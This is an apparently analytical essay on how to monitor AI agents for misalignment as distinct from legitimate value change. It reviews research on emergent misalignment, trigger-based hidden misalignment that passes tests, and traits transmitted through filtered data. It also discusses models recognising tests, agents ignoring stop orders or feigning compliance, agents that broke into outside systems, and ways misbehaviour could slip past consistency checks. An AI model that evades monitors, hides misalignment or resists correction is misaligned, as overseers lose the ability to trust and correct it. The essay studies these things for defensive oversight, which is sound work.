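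By this criterion, the insurer may choose between speed and proof, but whether a customer sent a receipt is a matter of fact. There are also limits that no preference should override, and Gabriel suggests looking for them in human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He notes that people agree more widely on rights not to be harmed than on rights to goods and services. A monitor can therefore use human rights to rule out some conduct, but not to decide how quickly an insurer should pay.

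Many questions, such as what the minimum wage should be, mix facts and values, and the monitor has to separate the two before it can apply the test. Someone also has to decide who counts as reasonable, which is as hard for this test as it is for the rival standards of neutrality and pluralism.

The more serious problem is that a whole society can be wrong. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted grave injustices, and that people may be doing the same now. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a monitor might have treated the question as settled and flagged an agent that condemned slavery. People therefore need a way to challenge the monitor's list of settled questions.

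### Does the system behave the same way unobserved?

An operator that has openly chosen a policy normally wants the agent to follow it everywhere. If an agent follows it in tests but not in real use, either the operator has two policies or the agent isn't following the one it was given.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that training can make a model misaligned only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the user's message. Attempts to correct a model can have a similar result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some interventions hid the misalignment without removing it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a trigger. Such a model can pass a test without recognising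 it as one, because ordinary test questions may lack the trigger.

A monitor can compare the agent's decisions on test claims with its decisions on similar real ones. But the monitor can't be sure when a model thinks it is unobserved, because models can recognise tests without mentioning it.

A misaligned agent can pass a consistency check if it misbehaves the same way in every setting, for example by falsely marking awkward claims as withdrawn. Inconsistent behavior may also have an innocent explanation, such as a payment tool missing from the test copy or different instructions for different countries. The monitor should rule out such explanations before it treats a difference as concealment.

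### Does it keep to its task and accept correction?

Gabriel asks what principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. He thinks they would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, both for safety and because they value their own freedom.

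A mistake about an agent's values does less harm if people can correct the agent. One agent might say in a survey that society needs radical restructuring, but settle claims by the rules and change course when its operator tells it to. An agent with conventional opinions that keeps editing files after its operator has told it to stop is a more urgent problem.

The monitor can test for this by giving a copy of the agent a correction and watching what the copy does over the next fifty claims. The monitor shouldn't rely on the copy's reply, because an agent can name the right goal and still fail to pursue it.

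An agent that follows a dishonest operator's instructions to cheat customers will pass a test of obedience, while one that refuses to destroy evidence will fail, though most people would say it was right to refuse. The monitor can reduce this problem by distinguishing open refusal from resistance. An agent that declines an order and explains why leaves the decision with people, whereas one that pretends to comply or works around the order does not.

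### Does misalignment spread further than an opinion would?

A monitor might be able to tell a difference of opinion from misalignment by asking the model about unrelated subjects. This would work if a difference of opinion stays within its subject while misalignment appears in every subject. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on others, partly supports this assumption.

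Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the figure rose to about 50%.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the flawed code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference.

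There are at least two explanations for why harmful training on a narrow task causes broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions in the model's activations, and that these directions exist before the harmful training. Keeping them out of the activations during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced it. A competing explanation is that some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour as a by-product.

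However, the spread is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe misalignment that is broad but varies from question to question. Domingues and colleagues measured this variation by training eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and testing for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is:

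Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, its score is 0.2, because it has moved a fifth of the way towards always deceiving.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the training method may have left much of the Qwen model unchanged. Gemma 4 31B hardly changed on most behaviours but scored 0.425 on deception. The models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but scored 0.18 on discrimination. A monitor that tests only a few unrelated subjects can therefore miss misalignment.

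A monitor can also mistake an ideology for misalignment, because political opinions learned on one topic can spread to others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, but leaned either left or right. Each version of the model moved in the same political direction as its training answers on criminal justice and the environment. Even preferences about food and holidays shifted. Answers to unrelated control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

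Material that was not openly political also produced the effect. Fifty examples of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual problems in terms of wider structures, moved the model about 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3, and mixing in an equal amount of general data reduced it.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found a similar connection between topics in survey answers. Training a model to match people's answers on one topic also brought it closer to their answers on nearly every other topic, probably because the topics overlap. For example, a question about religion may also concern politics or gender.

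A broad change may also reflect confusion. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right. The southern model sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9. When Terry asked why, it sometimes defended the rating and sometimes corrected it to 9. Terry suggests that the training may have made the models less coherent or just taught them to express opinions.

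A monitor can check for confusion by asking the same question in different ways. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) does this with 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame public controversies from opposing sides, and measures whether the model's position stays the same. A stable position suggests that the model isn't answering at random, but doesn't show that the position is legitimate.

It is therefore more useful for a monitor to look at what has spread, since breadth alone doesn't distinguish misalignment from a difference of opinion. If a model's views on tax, crime and the environment have moved in the same political direction, it has probably acquired an ideology. If it has begun to deceive people on several unrelated subjects, misalignment is more likely.

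Even this distinction can be unclear. The right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time when asked open questions about what it thought of particular groups of people, while the original gave none. These experiments relied on deliberate training and mostly measured what models said, so they don't show how widely a change would affect an agent's work.

### Five cases

The table applies the five tests to five imagined cases. "Yes" means that the system passes.

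| Case | Authority | Disclosure | Disagreement | Consistency | Correction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer announces that its chatbot will now give opinions on policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| A campaign runs an openly partisan agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its facts are right | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| An agent becomes resentful after repetitive work | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed: unauthorised drift, but perhaps not misalignment |
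| A religious community trains a derivative on its ethics | Yes, for its members | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Disputed: legitimate for people who choose it |
| A model hides from its users that it follows a state's line | Only under that state's law | No | No, where it denies facts | Unknown | Yes, from its developer | Disputed: not legitimate, but perhaps not misaligned |

A monitor shouldn't judge an agent by how many tests it passes, because different failures call for different responses. If the only problem is that nobody informed the users, the operator can inform them. If an agent works around an order to stop, the operator should disconnect its tools immediately, even if the agent passes the other four tests.

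Nobody authorised the change in the resentful agent, so the operator has good reason to reverse it. But the repetitive-work experiment didn't measure decisions, so calling the agent misaligned would require evidence from its work. The operator can delete the notes that carry the resentment into later sessions without first settling whether the agent is misaligned.

Adults in a religious community who choose an AI adviser that reflects their faith have a strong claim to one. The claim is weaker if the community also uses the agent to assess job applicants of other faiths, or if the agent gives false medical information. Gabriel accepts that societies may adopt their own principles, but does not accept that local agreement justifies harming people.

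The derivative may also have changed in ways the community never approved. In another of Graham and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 was trained on accurate food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine. Its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions then fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on a community's teaching about diet might similarly affect an agent's answers about medicine.

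The community could get an early indication of how training would change a model by showing the original model a few of the training examples and then asking it about other subjects. Graham and colleagues found that this often revealed the direction of the change, though training usually moved the model further and sometimes changed answers that the examples had not affected.

Reading the training data may not be enough either, particularly if another model wrote it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and the experimenters removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned. The community should therefore test the finished derivative on subjects outside its teaching.

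The model that follows the state's line does what its developer and government want, so it may not be misaligned under the narrow definition, which concerns only the people entitled to direct it. But its users don't know about the rule it follows, and some of what it tells them is false. A system can therefore be aligned with the people who control it and still not be legitimate. If the developer disclosed the rule, users could allow for it or choose another model, but some of what the model tells them would still be false.

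### What 229 alarms would mean

Even a fairly accurate monitor would raise many false alarms, because misaligned agents are probably much less common than other agents. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agents, of which 100 are misaligned, 1,000 have changed legitimately and 8,900 haven't changed. All the figures are invented for illustration:

| Agents | Number | Chance of a flag | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
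| Misaligned | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Legitimately changed | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Unchanged | 8,900 | 1% | 89 |
| All | 10,000 | | 229 |

Of the 229 flags, 90 are correct, or 39%. If operators shut down every flagged agent, they would stop 139 that had done nothing wrong. Catching all 100 misaligned agents would raise the share of correct flags only to 42%, because the false alarms would remain. If only ten of the 10,000 agents were misaligned and nothing else changed, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

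A flag should therefore only start an investigation. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. They would confirm 81 correct flags and about 14 false ones, so 85% of the confirmed flags would be correct. This works only if the reviewers look at evidence that the monitor didn't use, such as the operator's approvals, the agent's notes and its real decisions. If they just reread the answers that triggered the flag, they are likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

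Some agents could do harm before a review is finished. The operator could suspend the riskiest powers first, for example by letting a flagged claims agent keep sorting documents but not reject claims. If an agent is moving money without permission, the operator should stop it immediately and review it afterward.

The operator also needs a right of appeal. It should be able to see why the monitor flagged its agent, produce the instructions that authorised the change, and put its case to someone who took no part in the original decision. Appeals matter most for agents with unusual but legitimate values, which in the example are five times as likely as unchanged agents to face a false alarm. If many of these agents serve one religious or political minority, that minority will repeatedly have to defend itself against false alarms.

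Repeated checks would make false alarms more likely. If the monitor checked every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent results, a legitimately changed agent would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). When an appeal succeeds, the monitor should therefore add the approved difference to the agent's reference so that it doesn't trigger another alarm. The approval should cover only that version of the agent, since a later change could be misalignment.

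Appeals by operators won't help people affected by the ten misaligned agents that the monitor never flagged. When an agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer needs a way to ask for a human decision, even if the agent has passed every check. If several customers complain about the same agent, the monitor should examine it again.

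## Who would do the monitoring, and what would they need?

Most of the studies that found changes in models lasted weeks or months, and nobody is obliged to continue them. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for a permanent system that would ask many models the same questions every day or every week and keep all the answers. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on AI Watchman, and Alex Engler directs the university's centre on media, technology and democracy. Their article is about what chatbots and search engines tell people about politics, so it does not settle who would monitor agents as they work.

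### Why a single audit is not enough

Metaxa and Engler describe four features that make language models hard to study, with the mnemonic DEEP:

- **Dynamic:** A model's answers vary by chance and with the web pages it finds, and developers may change the model or its instructions without saying so.
- **Ephemeral:** Many answers leave no record that researchers can consult later. Google's AI Overviews, for example, vanish when the user closes the page.
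- **Embedded:** A model runs inside other software, including filters that alter or block requests. Two services can therefore advertise the same model and behave differently, and a phone may run a smaller model than the one in the cloud.
- **Personalised:** Chatbots increasingly remember a user's job, preferences and past conversations, so two people can get different answers to the same question.

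A single audit can miss a temporary change. AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, but a week later they had returned to their usual level. An audit a month earlier or later would probably have missed the rise. Metaxa and Engler compare their plan with research on education and employment, where federal agencies have paid for decades of repeated surveys of the same people.

Repeating the questions reveals changes over time and preserves answers that would otherwise disappear, but it doesn't show the effect of a consumer app's filters or a user's history. However long it ran, a monitor that sent questions through a programming interface from a blank account could miss how the chatbot answers a user whose politics are stored in its memory. The monitor would also have to test the consumer apps on several kinds of device and recruit volunteers to ask questions from their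 own accounts, as the Princeton researchers did with 160 ChatGPT users.

Outsiders would find it even harder to monitor an agent at work, because they can't question it or read its notes. At most, Metaxa and Engler's system might reveal a change in the underlying model, which would give the insurer a reason to retest its claims agent.

### Money, access and legal protection

Metaxa and Engler expect cost to be the most immediate obstacle. They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, and researchers often pay the market price each time. They want AI companies to offer cheaper options for research, and foundations and universities to develop infrastructure that many groups can share. They also want a future US administration to revive the social science directorate of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and start a programme on the information ecosystem that includes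 this kind of monitoring.

Metaxa and Engler don't think researchers can rely on AI companies' goodwill. Social media platforms repeatedly changed the terms of researchers' access to their data, and AI companies have the same reason to be wary, because the data may lead to public criticism. They argue that good evidence would also bring companies deserved praise and useful suggestions. That may persuade a company whose model does well, but one that expects a bad result has little reason to help. Voluntary access may therefore cover mainly the models that need monitoring least.

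Some social media companies also took legal action to discourage research in the public interest. Metaxa and Engler fear that some AI companies will do the same, so they ask legislators for a safe harbour, a law that would protect people who audit models, monitor them or study their users. They also ask universities to be ready to defend such work. The legal protection could be fairly narrow. It would have to cover automated questioning and the right to keep and publish the answers, but it needn't protect researchers who collect strangers' private conversations or overload a service.

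Metaxa and Engler are researchers in this field, so they could benefit from the funding they ask for. But there is other evidence of the need, because Cen, Vasilyev and Facchini separately found changes that providers had not announced.

### Two million questions a year

Suppose a monitor asks ten models 200 questions every week and repeats each question 20 times:

200 × 20 × 10 × 52 = 2,080,000 queries a year

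If the questions cover ten topics, this gives 400 answers per topic from each model every week, which is plenty to track each topic but too few to test each question separately. Testing them separately, with the 113 answers per question calculated earlier, would bring the total to nearly 12 million answers.

Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If a provider charges $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes, and each question takes 100 tokens and each answer 500, the year's questions would cost about $11,000. Having a second model score the answers might add a third. The best models may cost several times as much, but a university could still afford this version of the plan. Running the plan in ten languages and from five kinds of user account would take 104 million queries and cost over half a million dollars before scoring.

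Agent tasks cost far more, because the model rereads its instructions, notes and earlier steps each time it acts. If a task has 50 steps and the model reads an average of 10,000 tokens at each, one run uses 500,000 tokens and costs about $1. Running 100 tasks 20 times each on ten agents every month comes to 240,000 runs a year. That is about a ninth of the number of questions but would cost more than 20 times as much.

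People also have to write and translate the questions, check the scoring model against human scores, and investigate alarms. Their salaries could easily exceed the bill for queries. If ten research groups each ran the basic plan, they would pay ten times for much the same answers. They could save money by collecting one shared set of answers and scoring it separately, although a mistake in the collection would then affect all ten groups.

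### Who can see what?

No possible monitor can see everything, and each has some reason to overlook a problem or exaggerate one:

| Monitor | What it can see | Incentives | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records, weights and instructions; for closed models, also the requests | To find faults early, but avoid bad publicity | Its board, the courts, and outsiders if they can detect the error |
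| Operator | Its own agent's instructions, notes and decisions | To keep the agent reliable and cheap | Customers who complain, and regulators of its industry |
| Independent researchers | Answers from any model they can query; the weights of open-weight models | To publish striking results, and perhaps to keep a funder or discounted access | Researchers who repeat the test |
| Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | To find problems, but keep their access | The developer, and rarely anyone else, because few people see the same evidence |
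| Governments | What laws and contracts oblige companies to disclose | To protect the public, but perhaps also to favour agreeable answers | Courts, legislatures and voters |

Developers already watch agents' activity for unauthorised conduct, but this can miss a shift in an agent's priorities if the agent stays within its permissions. Developers are also poor judges of their own models' politics. Metaxa and Engler argue that a model's political answers partly reflect the goals of the company's leaders and the political pressures on them. They cite a Stanford index showing that developers have become less transparent.

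An operator can see more about its own agent than anyone else can, but may have little reason to look. If the claims agent becomes suspicious of people who lose receipts, the insurer pays out less, and the customers who receive less may never learn that the agent treated them differently.

Independent researchers can show that a model has changed, but seldom why. An evaluator inside the company can look up what the developer altered but may not be free to publish it, so the two would achieve more by working together. For example, when AI Watchman recorded more refusals about Israel, an evaluator inside OpenAI could have checked whether the company had changed a filter, the model's instructions or nothing.

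### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They made these promises after agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, and the promises concern safety, not political values.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant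 business with the company they assess.

A month later Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, meaning that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose its partnership with the company.

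The METR team has more freedom. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, its six members have tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish without prior approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

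Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these, along with details from news reports, with METR's terms at Anthropic:

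| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
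| Publishing | No approval needed; redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says that its access is not like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. She adds that only two seem able to talk to employees, who could tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments as voluntary and useful but concludes that they fall short of the September promise.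 He also thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

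Evaluators need time as well as access. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

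None of the assessments described in these announcements covers political answers or an agent's ordinary priorities at work, but their method could. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by developers. A developer could claim that in August it changed nothing about how its model handles the topic of Israel, and an evaluator with access to the records could check. Checking such a claim would require much less of METR or Apollo Research than deciding whether a model's politics are fair.

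### What do present rules require?

The US government has rules about ideology in the models it buys. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should apply the July 2025 order against "woke" AI. Under its two principles, language models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

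Agencies must obtain from a vendor at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some uses they may ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, its filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. They should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

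The agency should make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the Office's director extends them.

Free open-source models are largely exempt. Agencies should still examine such a model before they use it, but they don't have to impose the contract terms, since there may be no vendor to accept them. If a contractor sells the agency a product built on the same model, the requirements apply, and the agency may ask what the contractor changed.

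M-26-04 requires documents at the time of purchase but no regular testing afterwards. A footnote suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. Otherwise, an agency would learn of drift mainly from its users, and a user who sees one answer at a time is unlikely to notice a gradual change. The memo's focus on what developers intend is also poorly suited to drift, because an agent that learns from its own notes can change without anyone intending it.

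The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, goes much further and mentions drift by name. Its contract clause requires the contractor to:

- give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety;
- check at least once a year, unless the government specifies another interval, that the system still complies;
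- let the department log interactions and monitor performance over time;
- explain, on request, how it has modified another company's model and how it looks for bias and drift.

This clause comes closer to monitoring values than the other rules and promises described here, but it leaves large gaps. Some of the changes that Facchini and Vasilyev found took weeks or days, so an annual check could easily miss them. The contractor does the testing and initially decides which changes are material. It gives the results to the department on request, but not to the public. The clause also doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

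Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers more of the industry but doesn't mention political values among its main concerns. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

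Under a European Union code of practice, developers of the largest models must mitigate the risk of harmful manipulation, which Metaxa and Engler think could include political manipulation. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of these systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, will have to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, not settling household claims, so the insurer's agent would probably fall outside it. Even if a system is on the list, a gradual change in its priorities might never cause a reportable incident.

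American states have done little about chatbots' political answers. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found some bills on election misinformation from chatbots, none of which had become law. States can still sue after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That lawsuit concerns unauthorised conduct, not political views.

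None of these rules or promises requires an independent body to regularly measure a model's political answers or an agent's priorities and publish the results.

### What a monitor would need from developers and operators

Every response should carry the exact model version, as Facchini advises, and a record of the standing instructions, filters and default settings. The developer could publish a hash of each rather than reveal its contents. Outsiders could then tell, for example, that a filter had changed on 1 September while the weights had not. A developer could still publish false hashes, but an embedded evaluator could check them.

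A hash shows that something has changed but not what or why, so the developer also needs a dated log of its changes and who approved them. The insurer needs a similar log for its agent's instructions and tools.

When a developer retires a closed model, it could keep a copy and make it available to researchers for a few weeks each year. It would have to keep the instructions and filters too, or the researchers would be testing a different system from the one people had used.

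An agent's operator should keep dated copies of its memory and record the session in which the agent wrote each note. Those notes may contain customers' addresses, illnesses and bank details. The operator should keep them only for a limited time, remove names before an outsider reads them, and run tests on its own machines where possible, so that it shares only the scores. But removing too much can hide a problem. A reviewer who can't see any addresses won't notice if the agent has become suspicious of one neighbourhood. Replacing each postcode with a consistent code would preserve the pattern without revealing where anyone lives.

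Monitors also need shared tests, because results from different questions are hard to compare. But if all the questions are public, a developer can train its model to do well on them. Suppose a test has 200 public questions and 60 secret ones on the same topics. If a model's score improves by ten points on the public questions but only two on the secret ones, the model has probably adapted to the test.

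The developer of a closed model receives every question the monitor sends, so the secret questions don't stay secret for long. The monitor could replace 20 of the 60 questions every quarter, leaving 40 in common between consecutive waves, and publish the retired ones so that critics can examine them. With an open-weight model, the monitor can run the test on its own machines without revealing the questions.

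Developers should also have the right of appeal that operators need, and so should monitors in disputes about access. Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This is better than no recourse, but a panel that none of the parties controls would be more credible, because the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

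### Would this become ideological policing?

A system that records the political views of every major model could help a government punish views it dislikes. The federal order on purchasing has "woke" in its title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, described the order's main target as diversity, equity and inclusion. Axios observes that the guidance, M-26-04, reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. But it leaves "ideological dogmas" undefined, so another administration could apply the same words to quite different views.

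Metaxa and Engler, who call the order misguided and harmful, also mention a warning from Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology. She foresees laws that would stop models from giving information about reproductive healthcare. A weekly record of what every model says about abortion would be very useful to a government that wanted to enforce such a law.

Academic monitors can have political views too. Metaxa and Engler question whether political neutrality benefits the public, because they think misinformation and echo chambers are more pervasive on the right. They may be correct, but a conservative developer could reasonably ask whether monitors with this opinion would treat its model fairly.

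One reply is that developers already influence the politics of their models. Without monitoring, that influence continues, but only the developers know how it is changing. This is a good argument for measurement, but it doesn't show that a government should act on the results.

Several independent monitors would also help, provided that they differ in politics, funding and country. If a conservative group and a progressive group score the same answers and find the same shift, critics will find it hard to dismiss. Their agreement counts for less if both groups use the same model as the judge. Publishing the methods and answers also makes the findings harder to dismiss, because critics can rescore the answers themselves.

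The most important safeguard is to separate measurement from punishment. One body would measure the model and report what had changed, and another would decide whether the change broke a law. The Energy Department's clause doesn't separate these roles, because the government approves the tests, judges whether the contractor has complied and can withhold payment. The contractor gets time to correct a violation, but the clause doesn't provide for an independent reviewer.

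Separation has limits, because anyone can use published results, including a government that wants to punish a developer. Bad publicity can also punish a developer. One that fears headlines about bias might train its model to hedge or refuse more often, which would improve some scores but make the model less useful.

For these reasons, a law requiring disclosure would be safer than one requiring particular views. A duty to keep version records, announce changes and allow testing applies equally to left-leaning and right-leaning models. The law could then penalise developers that conceal a change or lie about it. The objection is also weaker for most agents at work, since checking whether a claims agent follows the insurer's policy on receipts requires no political judgement.

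Governments have a stronger case for setting standards when they buy a model than when they regulate one. A tax office can reasonably refuse a chatbot that campaigns for a party, and M-26-04 doesn't govern how people outside the agencies use AI. But a customer as large as the federal government can affect the models everyone else uses if developers find it cheaper to maintain a single version. Independent monitors could check for this effect by asking the government and consumer versions the same questions.
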